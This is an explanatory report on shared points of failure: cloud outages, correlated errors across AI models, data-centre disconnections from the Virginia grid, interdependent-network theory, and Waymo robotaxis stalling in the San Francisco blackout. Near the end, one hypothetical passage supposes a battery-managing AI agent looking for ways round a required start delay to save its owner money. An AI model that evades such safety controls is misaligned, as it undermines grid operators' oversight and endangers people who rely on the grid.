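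The shared fraction is hard to know in practice. Engineers can measure how often a system fails by watching it, but a rare shared failure may not have happened yet. Before July 2024, a hospital's records would have contained little evidence that its check-in desks, laboratory and pharmacy could all stop in the same hour.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Spares can also cause a failure by interfering with each other. This caused an outage in October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage.

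DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it by looking up its address in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory. One AWS program regularly drew up plans for the directory entries, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, carried them out. AWS ran the copies independently in three locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

Late on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but while it worked, another Enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor then replaced that plan with its own older one. The other Enactor, which was clearing away outdated plans, deleted the older plan, leaving the directory with no address for the database. The automation could not recover from an empty entry, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

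AWS restored the directory in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. This created so much work that tasks expired before they finished and went back into the queue, making it longer. Companies that rented the servers could not start new ones, and callers to some customer-service lines heard busy tones or silence.

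This account does not involve AI either. Each Enactor would have worked properly alone, and the failure required two of them, one unusually delayed.

In *AI Horizon Scanning*, Cortês, Liddle and colleagues (2024) had warned of over-reliance on cloud computing a year earlier. They belong to P3395, a working group drafting an AI safety standard for the engineering body IEEE, but the paper gives their own views, not IEEE's. They wanted to forbid single points of failure in critical infrastructure and saw the CrowdStrike crash as a possible sign of what more AI in such systems would bring.

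CrowdStrike is an awkward example for the argument Cortês and colleagues make. They placed the affected machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, whereas Microsoft counted Windows devices generally, many of them ordinary desktop computers. The Amazon outage fits their warning about the cloud much better. They acknowledged that the CrowdStrike update had no AI component as such, but doubted that an incident of this scale could be unrelated to the spread of AI. It easily could be, since a faulty update from the antivirus company McAfee sent large numbers of Windows XP computers into repeated restarts in April 2010, long before today's language models. The argument for worrying about AI has to rest on the risks AI models themselves would add as a shared component.

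### The same model in many organisations

A widely used AI model can become unavailable, like any online service (Microsoft's outage of November 2026 is a recent example). It can also stay available and give everyone the same wrong answer, which is harder to notice. When a computer crashes, its user knows at once, but when a model wrongly rejects a job applicant at forty companies, each company sees one ordinary rejection.

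Researchers call the use of one model or program by many organisations a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this mathematically in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave them collectively worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

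This seems paradoxical because it means a more accurate tool can produce worse results. In a hypothetical example, two companies each want to hire one person from the same pool, which contains one outstanding applicant. A coin toss decides which company chooses first. Each company's recruiters spot the outstanding applicant 40% of the time, and a screening program does so 60% of the time. Recruiters at different companies make independent mistakes, but if the program misses the applicant at one company, it also misses them at the other.

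| Who screens | Chance that company A gets the applicant | Chance that company B does | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at both | 32% | 32% | 64% |
| Program at A, recruiters at B | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| Program at both | 30% | 30% | 60% |

If both companies use recruiters, the one that chooses first has a 40% chance. The other has a 40% chance in the remaining 60% of cases, or 24%, so the average is 32%. Company A can raise its chance to 48% by buying the program, which lowers Company B's to 28%. Company B can then raise its own chance to 30% by buying the program too. At that point neither company gains by going back to recruiters on its own, although both are worse off than when they started. The applicant also loses, because a second company using the same program won't notice what the first one missed.

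Monoculture can also benefit applicants. Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that if every company likes the same people, those people receive several offers and can pick the job they prefer, while the companies still fill about as many posts. The average applicant may gain. But each person's result then depends much more on a single judgement, so people the model misjudges have fewer other chances.

### How often different models make the same mistake

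Companies could avoid a monoculture by buying from different AI suppliers, provided the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice answers. One, from the Helm leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the team took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

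On Helm, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both answered incorrectly would have chosen the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

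This last result suggests that having a choice of suppliers may give less protection as models improve, since buyers will generally want the more accurate ones. In the Helm data, one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

Random guessing is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may fall for the same trick exam question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Changing these choices can drastically change the conclusion. The 60% figure therefore shows that errors often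 coincide, which matters to a buyer looking for a second opinion, but not that AI models' errors coincide more than those of human experts would.

The same caution applies to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. Any sensible forecasters would show some correlation, because two people who each give an event a 10% chance are wrong by the same amount and in the same direction if it happens. Some of the answers were also probably in the models' training data, which would make the models look more alike. The study suggests overlapping training data, similar designs and similar training from human feedback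 as explanations, but its measurements do not separate their effects.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model answered sets of 50 questions, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters: *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*), where *N* is the number of agents and *r* the correlation. Ten agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand would be equivalent to only about 1.5, because the result can never exceed 1 divided by 0.68. The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for one agent alone. With a margin of error of about five percentage points, this does not show that the group did worse, but it gives no sign of the improvement that ten independent opinions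 would have brought.

Shared errors are a particular problem when one AI system checks another. Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark other models' answers. When both made the same mistake, the marker counted the wrong answer as right, so each marker overrated models that were less accurate than itself. It often overrated models from its own company even more. A hospital that used one model to check another's summaries of patient records would miss the errors that both models make.

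The hiring test in the same study is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. With 20 companies, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each company had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been left out. But if all 20 had judged every applicant perfectly, they would have picked the same top quarter and left out 75%. The simulation confirms that the models tend to reject the same people, but it doesn't show how many of those rejections were mistakes, because some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

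### When one good supplier is safer

Sharing a supplier can still be reasonable. A large company can afford specialists, quick repairs and careful testing that a hundred small ones cannot. Suppose a hundred shops each run their own payment system, and each system fails on five days a year. The shops lose 500 shop-days of trade in total. If they all move to one supplier that fails on one day a year, they lose 100. Most shopkeepers would gladly accept all failing on the same day in exchange for failing less often.

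The argument works when the harm adds up, so that a hundred closed shops are a hundred times as bad as one, but it works less well when people depend on being able to go elsewhere. If one hospital in a city loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to another, unless every hospital has the same fault. A shared supplier would reduce the total hours that three hospitals are down if it failed less often than the 1% of the earlier example. But to match three independent systems on the risk that all the hospitals are down together, it could fail no more than one-millionth of the time, which no supplier of complex software can credibly promise.

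The supplier also has to be as reliable as it seems, and a short record is weak evidence of that. AWS publishes a summary after every event with broad and significant effects on customers and keeps it available for at least five years, so buyers can see past failures. But a supplier that averages one major failure a decade has about a 60% chance of a clean record over any five years. CrowdStrike's record before July 2024 was even shorter, with four successful files.

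Avoiding big suppliers also has risks. Organisations bought CrowdStrike's software to keep attackers out, and without it some would presumably have suffered break-ins. Sending out updates more slowly leaves some customers exposed to security holes for longer.

The choice between one AI model and several depends largely on how often their errors coincide. In a hypothetical hospital, one excellent model misreads 2% of medical scans, while three weaker models each misread 5% and decide by majority vote. If the weaker models' mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong only about 0.7% of the time, which is better than the excellent model. If all three models share half of their mistakes and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong about 2.7% of the time, which is worse. The correlations that Kim and colleagues found make the second case look more realistic, although exam questions are not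 scans. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion may have to get it from a source other than a language model, such as a radiologist who has not yet seen the model's answer.

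## Data centres and power grids that depend on each other

Data centres house the computers that run AI models and cloud services, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. The power grid that supplies them also depends on them, because its operators have to match supply to demand second by second and plan on large customers continuing to draw power. In July 2024, a fault on one line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, led many of them to disconnect from the grid at the same time.

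### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

The fullest account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a January 2025 report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protective switches cut the line off within a twentieth of a second, as they should.

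Automatic equipment then switched the line back on to see whether the fault had gone. This is normal practice because most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as when a branch touches the wire and falls away. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The equipment at each end of the line was set to try three times. The first attempts at the two ends coincided and the rest came separately, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the original. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

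Demand in the area fell by about 1,500 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. The entire drop came from data centres, about 60 of them according to press reports. Their own controls had switched them to backup power, and the power company had not disconnected any of them.

NERC asked the owners how those controls worked. During short disturbances, a data centre runs on an uninterruptible power supply, usually batteries that take over instantly and return the load to the grid once its voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel and a diesel engine, and their staff typically have to switch back to the grid by hand. Many sites also had a control that counted voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it moved the whole site to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it. Bauer (2025) called this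 the "3 strikes you're out" approach in a set of NERC slides, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

At the third dip, about 16 seconds after the first, some 1,260 MW disconnected from the grid and did not reconnect for hours.

Both settings were reasonable. Retrying a line usually restores power quickly, and three dips in a minute are a good reason to expect a fourth. Together they caused trouble because the retries produced three dips within a minute, which tripped the counters. If the power company had spaced its attempts so that each pair of dips came 70 seconds after the last pair, the counters would not have tripped, but customers would have waited longer for power after ordinary brief faults.

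### Why voltage rose when demand fell

A grid's generators all spin in step, at a speed that gives 60 cycles a second in North America. When demand suddenly drops, the generators meet less resistance and speed up. The effect on 10 July was small, with the frequency peaking at 60.047 cycles a second and returning to normal in about four minutes.

The rise in voltage was more local. Voltage drops along a power line, and the drop grows with the current. Suppose a company feeds a line at 105 units so that customers at the far end receive 100 when everyone is drawing power. If half the demand disappears, the drop shrinks from 5 units to roughly 2.5, and the remaining customers receive about 102.5. Operators also install devices called capacitor banks to hold the voltage up where demand is heavy, and these keep raising it after the demand is gone. In Virginia the voltage reached 7% above normal,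 and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down.

NERC concluded that neither rise had reached a dangerous level. But the operators had not expected the loss, because planners had always prepared for large power stations to fail suddenly, not for large customers to disconnect suddenly. The data centres and their equipment suppliers also held the relevant settings, so planners would have had to ask for them. As the trade magazine POWER pointed out, a data centre's own records show no problem during such an event, because the backup system worked and the computers stayed on.

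Fixed rules moved the data centres to backup power and would have done so whatever the computers were being used for, so this was not an AI failure. AI affects the problem mainly by increasing data centres' demand for electricity. In its 2025 forecast, PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other eastern states, expected peak demand to rise by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with 30,000 MW of that coming from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

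### The larger event of July 2026

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW occurred in the same area on 17 February 2025. A much bigger one followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service. According to PJM's account of the preliminary findings, data centres with 2,970 MW of demand moved to backup power, which raised the voltage and caused a second group with 1,099 MW to leave the grid. The total loss was about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two figures.

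In 2024, the data centres had mostly disconnected together because they all counted the same voltage dips, which is a common-cause failure. In 2026, the first disconnections also caused a second wave, of about 0.37 MW for every megawatt in the first. If every further wave had kept to that ratio, the total would have levelled off at around 4,700 MW. With a ratio above 1, it would have kept growing until few data centres were still connected, just as the selling in the flash crash grew once each contract changed hands often enough. The ratio depends on how many data centres are close together and how much overvoltage their equipment tolerates, so it could rise as more are built.

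The grid coped well when PJM's demand fell nearly 4%, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Operators reduced power stations' output and brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within the permitted limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows thirty. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. He recalled that the electronics in wind and solar farms also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines on keeping those farms connected. Anyone who had asked whether large customers might disconnect in the same way could have foreseen the 2024 event, although the exact match between the retries and the counters would have been hard to guess. By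 2026, after two similar losses in the same area, the risk was known.

Keeping data centres connected for longer could damage the computers and cooling equipment that their owners set the controls to protect, and could take customers' websites offline. Giving sites different settings is a less demanding way to remove some of the risk to the grid. If half the sites in a district disconnected after five voltage dips instead of three, fewer would leave at the same instant. Reconnecting also needs care, because 1,500 MW of demand returning all at once would disturb the grid in the opposite direction. NERC recommended agreeing in advance on how fast large customers may reconnect.

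### Power swings during AI training

Training a large AI model can disturb the grid even when every site stays connected. Thousands of chips work on the same calculation, and at regular intervals they stop to exchange results before any can continue, using much less power while they wait. Meta reported in 2024 that when the chips training its Llama 3 models paused or resumed together, a data centre's power use could change instantly by tens of megawatts.

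Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each use 1 kilowatt when calculating and 0.4 kilowatts when waiting. If they all switch together, the site's demand moves between 100 and 40 megawatts, perhaps every few seconds. The demand of a city that uses as much power hardly changes over a few seconds, because its residents do not all turn appliances on and off at the same time. In large grids, generators in distant regions naturally speed up and slow down slightly against each other in a regular rhythm. Changes in demand that match this rhythm can amplify these movements, much as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher.

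Grid operators have seen signs of this in practice. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) referred to sudden losses of demand and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" from large computing sites, and warned that these left little or no time to react. According to EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, NERC's concern covers cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centres as well as AI training, so the warning does not show how many of the oscillations came from training.

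The swings should be easier to fix than the sudden disconnections, since the company training the model controls the timing and the hardware. It can install batteries to absorb the swings, or limit how fast the chips change their power use. It can also make the chips do useless calculations while they wait, which is simple but wastes electricity.

### Alerts first, binding rules later

NERC began with a Level 2 alert in September 2025, which recommended actions to grid companies and asked them to report back. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) recorded from the replies that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers. In a text prepared before that alert, NERC (2026) also acknowledged that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses of demand.

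The 2026 document, dated 4 May, is a Level 3 alert, NERC's strongest kind. NERC had issued only two others in its 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert set out seven "Essential Actions" for grid companies on how they model, study, monitor and operate large computing sites. Despite the name, the actions were not mandatory. A note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), explained that companies had to answer 33 questions by 3 August but faced no penalty for not carrying out the actions.

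The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NERC in the United States. On 16 July 2026, six days before the 3,800 MW event, FERC ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). FERC also told NERC to require operators of large computing sites to register, since NERC's standards had not applied to them before.

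The first standards will not fix what went wrong in Virginia. PJM noted that they leave out minimum requirements for staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances. It expected NERC to add these in 2027, so it moved ahead on its own. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November 2026, and that PJM filed rules on staying connected that it explicitly tied to the July event.

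Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that NERC's draft standards apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. This size limit spares small firms paperwork, but it misses the combined load of smaller sites. Forty sites of 40 MW each would all fall below it. If they used the same counter and registered the same three voltage dips, 1,600 MW would disconnect at once, more than in 2024.

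### When two networks need each other

Physicists had been studying mutual dependence between networks for years before the Virginia event. The best-known theory comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010), which describes a power network whose stations need computers to control them and a communication network whose computers need electricity from those stations. Each station is paired with one computer, and if either fails, so does the other.

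A single network comes first. It consists of nodes (the stations) with links placed at random between them, and each node has *k* links on average. A shock destroys some nodes and leaves a share *p*. In the model, a surviving node works only if it is still connected to the main cluster, the one large group of linked nodes that spans the network. Call the share of working nodes *P*. A node with *k* random links on average has a chance of e^(−*kP*) that none of them leads to the main cluster, so

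*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

As the shock gets bigger, *P* shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at *p* = 1/*k*. With four links per node, a shock has to destroy 75% of the nodes before the main cluster disappears.

With two networks that need each other, a node must belong to the main cluster in its own network and its partner must belong to the main cluster in the other. If both networks have the same average number of links, the condition in brackets applies twice:

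*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

The small change to the formula has a large effect. Above a threshold of about *p* = 2.455/*k*, a sizeable part of both networks survives. Below it, the only solution is *P* = 0. With *k* = 4 the threshold is about 61%, so a shock that destroys 39% of the nodes is enough to bring down both networks. Solving the two equations for *k* = 4 gives these values:

| Nodes that survive the first shock | Still working in a single network | Still working in two dependent networks |
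|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

Even without a shock, a few nodes do not work because a random network leaves some with no links. Between the 62% and 60% rows, the slightly larger shock makes little difference to the single network but takes the pair from 37% to zero. An engineer testing the pair with gradually larger shocks would see moderate losses, then a collapse with little warning.

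The collapse happens in stages. At *p* = 60%, some of the surviving stations have lost their connection to the main cluster, which leaves 53% working. The computers that depended on the lost stations then fail and break up the communication network, which leaves 43%. That disables more stations, and the share falls to 39% and then 36%. For several more stages each loss is smaller than the last, so an operator could easily think the collapse was ending. Then the losses grow again until nothing is left. Simulations of finite networks by Buldyrev and colleagues agreed with the calculated threshold.

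They also found that having a few highly connected hubs stops making networks robust to random failures when the networks depend on each other. Many real networks have such hubs. Random failures seldom hit a hub, so a single network of this kind can lose most of its nodes and stay connected. But when two such networks are interdependent, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, and losing that node also removes the hub.

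Complete mutual dependence is an extreme assumption. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a model in which only some nodes depend on the other network, for instance because some computers have emergency power. The collapse was still sudden when 80% of the nodes were dependent, but when 10% were, it was gradual, as in a single network.

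The Virginia data centres all had the backup power that this seems to recommend, and their switch to it disturbed the grid. The theory can't represent that effect because each node in it either works or fails. A data centre on diesel power counts as working, even though the grid has just lost 50 MW of demand. The dependence is also different, because a power station in the model needs its computer to function, whereas the grid needs data centres to change their demand slowly. The theory is useful as a proof that two networks that are sound on their own can be fragile together, but its 39% figure can't be used to estimate how many data centres Virginia could lose.

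### What happened in Italy in 2003

The usual example of such a collapse is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. It affected more than 56 million people and trapped 30,000 on trains, according to Johnson, an accident researcher at the University of Glasgow. Buldyrev and colleagues wrote that the shutdown of power stations disabled parts of the communication network, "which in turn caused further breakdown of power stations". They illustrated this with three maps of Italy showing one station's failure spreading back and forth between the two networks.

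The maps show a simulation. The positions of the stations and servers are real, but the physicists assumed that each server got its power from the nearest station. Havlin and colleagues reprinted the maps and described them in the caption as a "cartoon of a typical cascade".

The official investigation gave a different account. UCTE, then the association of grid operators in much of continental Europe, set up a committee of experts, whose *Final Report of the Investigation Committee* (2004) puts the start at 3:01 in the morning in Switzerland, when electricity jumped from a power line to a tree and the line switched off. Attempts to switch it back on failed because the electrical conditions at its two ends had drifted too far apart. When a line switches off, its load moves to other lines, and this overloaded a second Swiss line. That line could carry the extra load for about 15 minutes, but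 the operators did not know this.

Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss control centre telephoned its counterpart in Rome and asked Italy to import 300 MW less. Italy did so within another ten minutes, but it was not enough. The appropriate measure would have been to shut down the pumps Italy was using to fill hydroelectric reservoirs, which accounted for about 3,500 MW of demand. At 3:25 the second line, probably sagging from the heat, also touched a tree. The remaining lines into Italy switched off almost together, and about 12 seconds later the Italian grid was isolated. Power stations disconnected one after another, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

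UCTE named four main reasons: the failure to reconnect the first line, the lack of urgency about the second, the unstable voltages in Italy, and the way the companies kept trees clear of their lines. None of these was a failed communication network. UCTE's members ran the grids, so they had some interest in finding the rules sound, but they had no obvious reason to hide a computer failure, which would have excused them more than a problem with trees did.

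Communication between the grid operators did matter. Bialek (2010), in *Critical Interrelations between ICT and Electricity System*, pointed to the lack of proper systems for the Swiss and Italian operators to communicate and cooperate. The blackout also damaged communication networks, and their partial failure seems to have hampered remote control of the grid. That failure may have made matters worse, but the official sequence of events accounts for the blackout without it.

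The Italian case is better evidence for the weakness of checking one failure at a time. European grid operators followed the "N-1 rule", under which the system must survive the loss of any single element. UCTE found that the grid complied with the rule until the first line failed. But the rule depended on people making the system safe again before a second failure. They had about a quarter of an hour to do so and spent most of it on a measure that was too small.

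### Whether more coupling makes a grid weaker

Two replies to the 2010 theory looked at what networks gain from being connected. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012) used a model in which each node carries a load and passes it to its neighbours when it has too much, like sand sliding down a pile. Adding a few links between two networks made large cascades in each less likely, because each could take some of the other's excess. Beyond an optimal number of links, the risk rose again because each network also received the other's worst overloads.

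Italy's links to its neighbours fit this pattern quite well. UCTE explained that European countries first connected their grids to help each other in emergencies. They later used the same lines for trade, which left less capacity for emergency help. By September 2003 Italy was scheduled to import 6,400 MW across its northern border in the middle of the night, so losing the links meant losing a large part of its supply.

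Korkali and colleagues (2017) questioned how the theory represents the spread of failures. In the simple model, failures pass from node to node. In a real grid, when a line fails, the current redistributes itself over the remaining lines according to physical laws and may overload one hundreds of kilometres away. Korkali and colleagues compared the simple model with models that calculated these flows and included the communication network's role in helping operators reduce the load during a cascade. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling between the power and communication networks made the grid less vulnerable, the opposite of what the simple model predicts.

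This result is hard to dismiss, because the Italian operators suffered from too little communication. But it holds only if the communication network fails in limited ways. If every control computer ran the same software and received one bad update, operators would lose the computers' help when they needed it. Whether a new connection makes a grid safer depends on what it lets people do in an emergency and whether both ends can fail for the same reason, not on the number of links alone.

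### Hijacked appliances

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated attacks on power grids using large numbers of hijacked internet-connected appliances that use a lot of power, such as air conditioners and heaters. By changing demand in many homes at once, an attacker could disturb the balance between supply and demand without breaking into any grid computer. In the simulations, such attacks could cause line failures and blackouts.

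Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied that the earlier simulations left out much of the equipment that protects real grids. They repeated the simulations with a more detailed model of a large grid, including the automatic systems that cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. In this model, an attack could still cause local outages or split the grid into parts, but it was very difficult to bring down the whole system.

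The July 2026 event gives the rebuttal some support. Nearly 4% of PJM's demand disappeared without warning, in a pattern nobody had planned for, and there was no blackout. But the event was an accident, and it removed demand, whereas an attack might add it. Huang and colleagues also relied on the grid's protections working as designed, and the data centres' protections worked as designed too. A realistic model has to include customers' protective settings as well as the grid's.

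### A scenario with AI agents in the grid

In all the cases so far, fixed rules or people made the decisions. AI agents might one day buy, sell and store electricity on behalf of homes, factories and power companies. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) examined this possibility at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin. Their paper, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, presents a hypothetical scenario of a future "smart grid", which uses data and automation to balance supply and demand. They call their method exploratory.

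Darius and colleagues considered four patterns that could emerge from such agents. Trading agents might herd and make prices swing. They might keep prices high without any agreement, as simulated power companies have done. Agents of different kinds might react to one another and make the market chaotic, or develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. The researchers warned that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven grid could cause a widespread blackout, but their scenario provides no evidence of how likely that is.

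Agents that run the same model can herd. Suppose 100,000 homes have batteries that charge at 5 kW, each controlled by an agent running the same model. Electricity has been cheapest at two in the morning, so all the batteries start charging then, which adds 500 MW of demand at once and makes the price jump. The next night, every agent picks three o'clock instead, and the peak moves by an hour. Each agent made a sensible choice given the prices it had seen. A trial in ten homes would have missed the problem, because 50 kW is too little demand to affect the price.

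This is the least speculative of the four patterns. The counters in Virginia did not learn or communicate, yet they moved 1,260 MW at once because they had the same setting and registered the same dips. Agents built on the same model would share much more than one setting. They could also react to things that a counter does not measure, such as a weather forecast or a rumour of a shortage, so they could be triggered without a disturbance on the grid.

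The simplest remedy is to make each battery wait a random time before it starts. If the starts were spread evenly over 100 minutes, the 100,000 batteries would add 5 MW a minute, slowly enough for power stations to adjust. If the batteries run a fixed program, the manufacturer only has to build in the delay once. But an agent that learns to save its owner money may find that waiting costs a few cents and look for ways to start earlier, so the delay would have to be built into the battery's hardware, where the agent cannot change it.

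## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco disrupted a fleet of driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Some of the taxis then blocked fire crews and an ambulance. AI did not cause the power failure, but it contributed directly to the disruption that followed because it drove the cars and kept them waiting when its confidence was low. AI had no such direct part in the CrowdStrike crash.

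### From the substation to the ambulance

A fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights at major junctions went dark.

Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software first requests confirmation from an employee, called a remote assistant, that it is safe to go. The car waits for the answer, even in a traffic lane. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explained that the assistant sends advice rather than driving the car, and that the car then normally proceeds.

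Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., requests to the assistants rose far above normal and their answers slowed down. At about 5:55, Waymo suspended its service and worked faster to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

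Weak mobile service may have added to the delay. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report that a Waymo spokesperson blamed both the outage's scale and its "impact on local connectivity". The filing five weeks later mentioned only the number of requests. Extra staff would not fix a connectivity problem, because they cannot answer a request that has not reached them.

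The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments too. It describes three occasions when a Waymo car got in the way of an emergency crew:

- At 2:20 p.m. the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in.
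- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown, and a Waymo blocked one of the units. Dispatchers called the hotline at 5:43, and one of them was still on hold ten minutes later.

At 5:46 Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire engine. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reported that his first messages about obstructions got a thumbs-up emoji in reply. At 8:24, after the two had spoken by phone, Mawakana wrote that all the locations were clear. She added that they had been clear since before 7 and that her staff had meant to tell him.

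The backlog of requests, the usual explanation, cannot be why the car at the substation blocked the firefighters, because that happened more than two and a half hours before requests surged.

### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blacked-out area at some point. Waymo logged 1,593 stops there that lasted at least two minutes and met the CPUC's definition of a stop where a car cannot proceed without outside help. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, confused stops with cars when it wrote in its summary of a city hearing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled.

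According to Waymo, more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 cars according to SFCTA. Waymo's percentage puts the number at 63 at most, though its count also includes cars parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo said in its blog post on the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been one long stop for every four or five signals crossed. The true proportion must be lower, because some cars stopped for ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving.

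The city's transport agency, SFMTA, used emergency calls, complaints and reports by bus drivers and fire officials to identify 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked public transport, delaying one bus or tram by 41 minutes. This count is surely too low, since city staff were too busy to record everything. Waymo's figure of 1,593 is too high as a count of obstructions, and the company has not released the locations and durations that would narrow the range.

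Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including 53 minutes in a single call. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, although the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. Reports of stopped cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had suspended its service by then, but refusing new passengers did not clear the cars already in the road.

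### How a backlog grows

An example with invented numbers shows how the delays could build up. If 60 requests arrive each minute and Waymo's assistants can clear only 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A new request then waits 15 minutes while the assistants clear the 600 ahead of it.

At 35 requests a minute, no lasting queue would have formed. A manager watching the waiting times would therefore have seen little wrong until requests passed 40 a minute, after which the delay would have grown every minute. This may be why the fleet coped for hours and then got into trouble quite suddenly. Even if requests then fell to 30 a minute, the assistants would need another hour to clear the queue.

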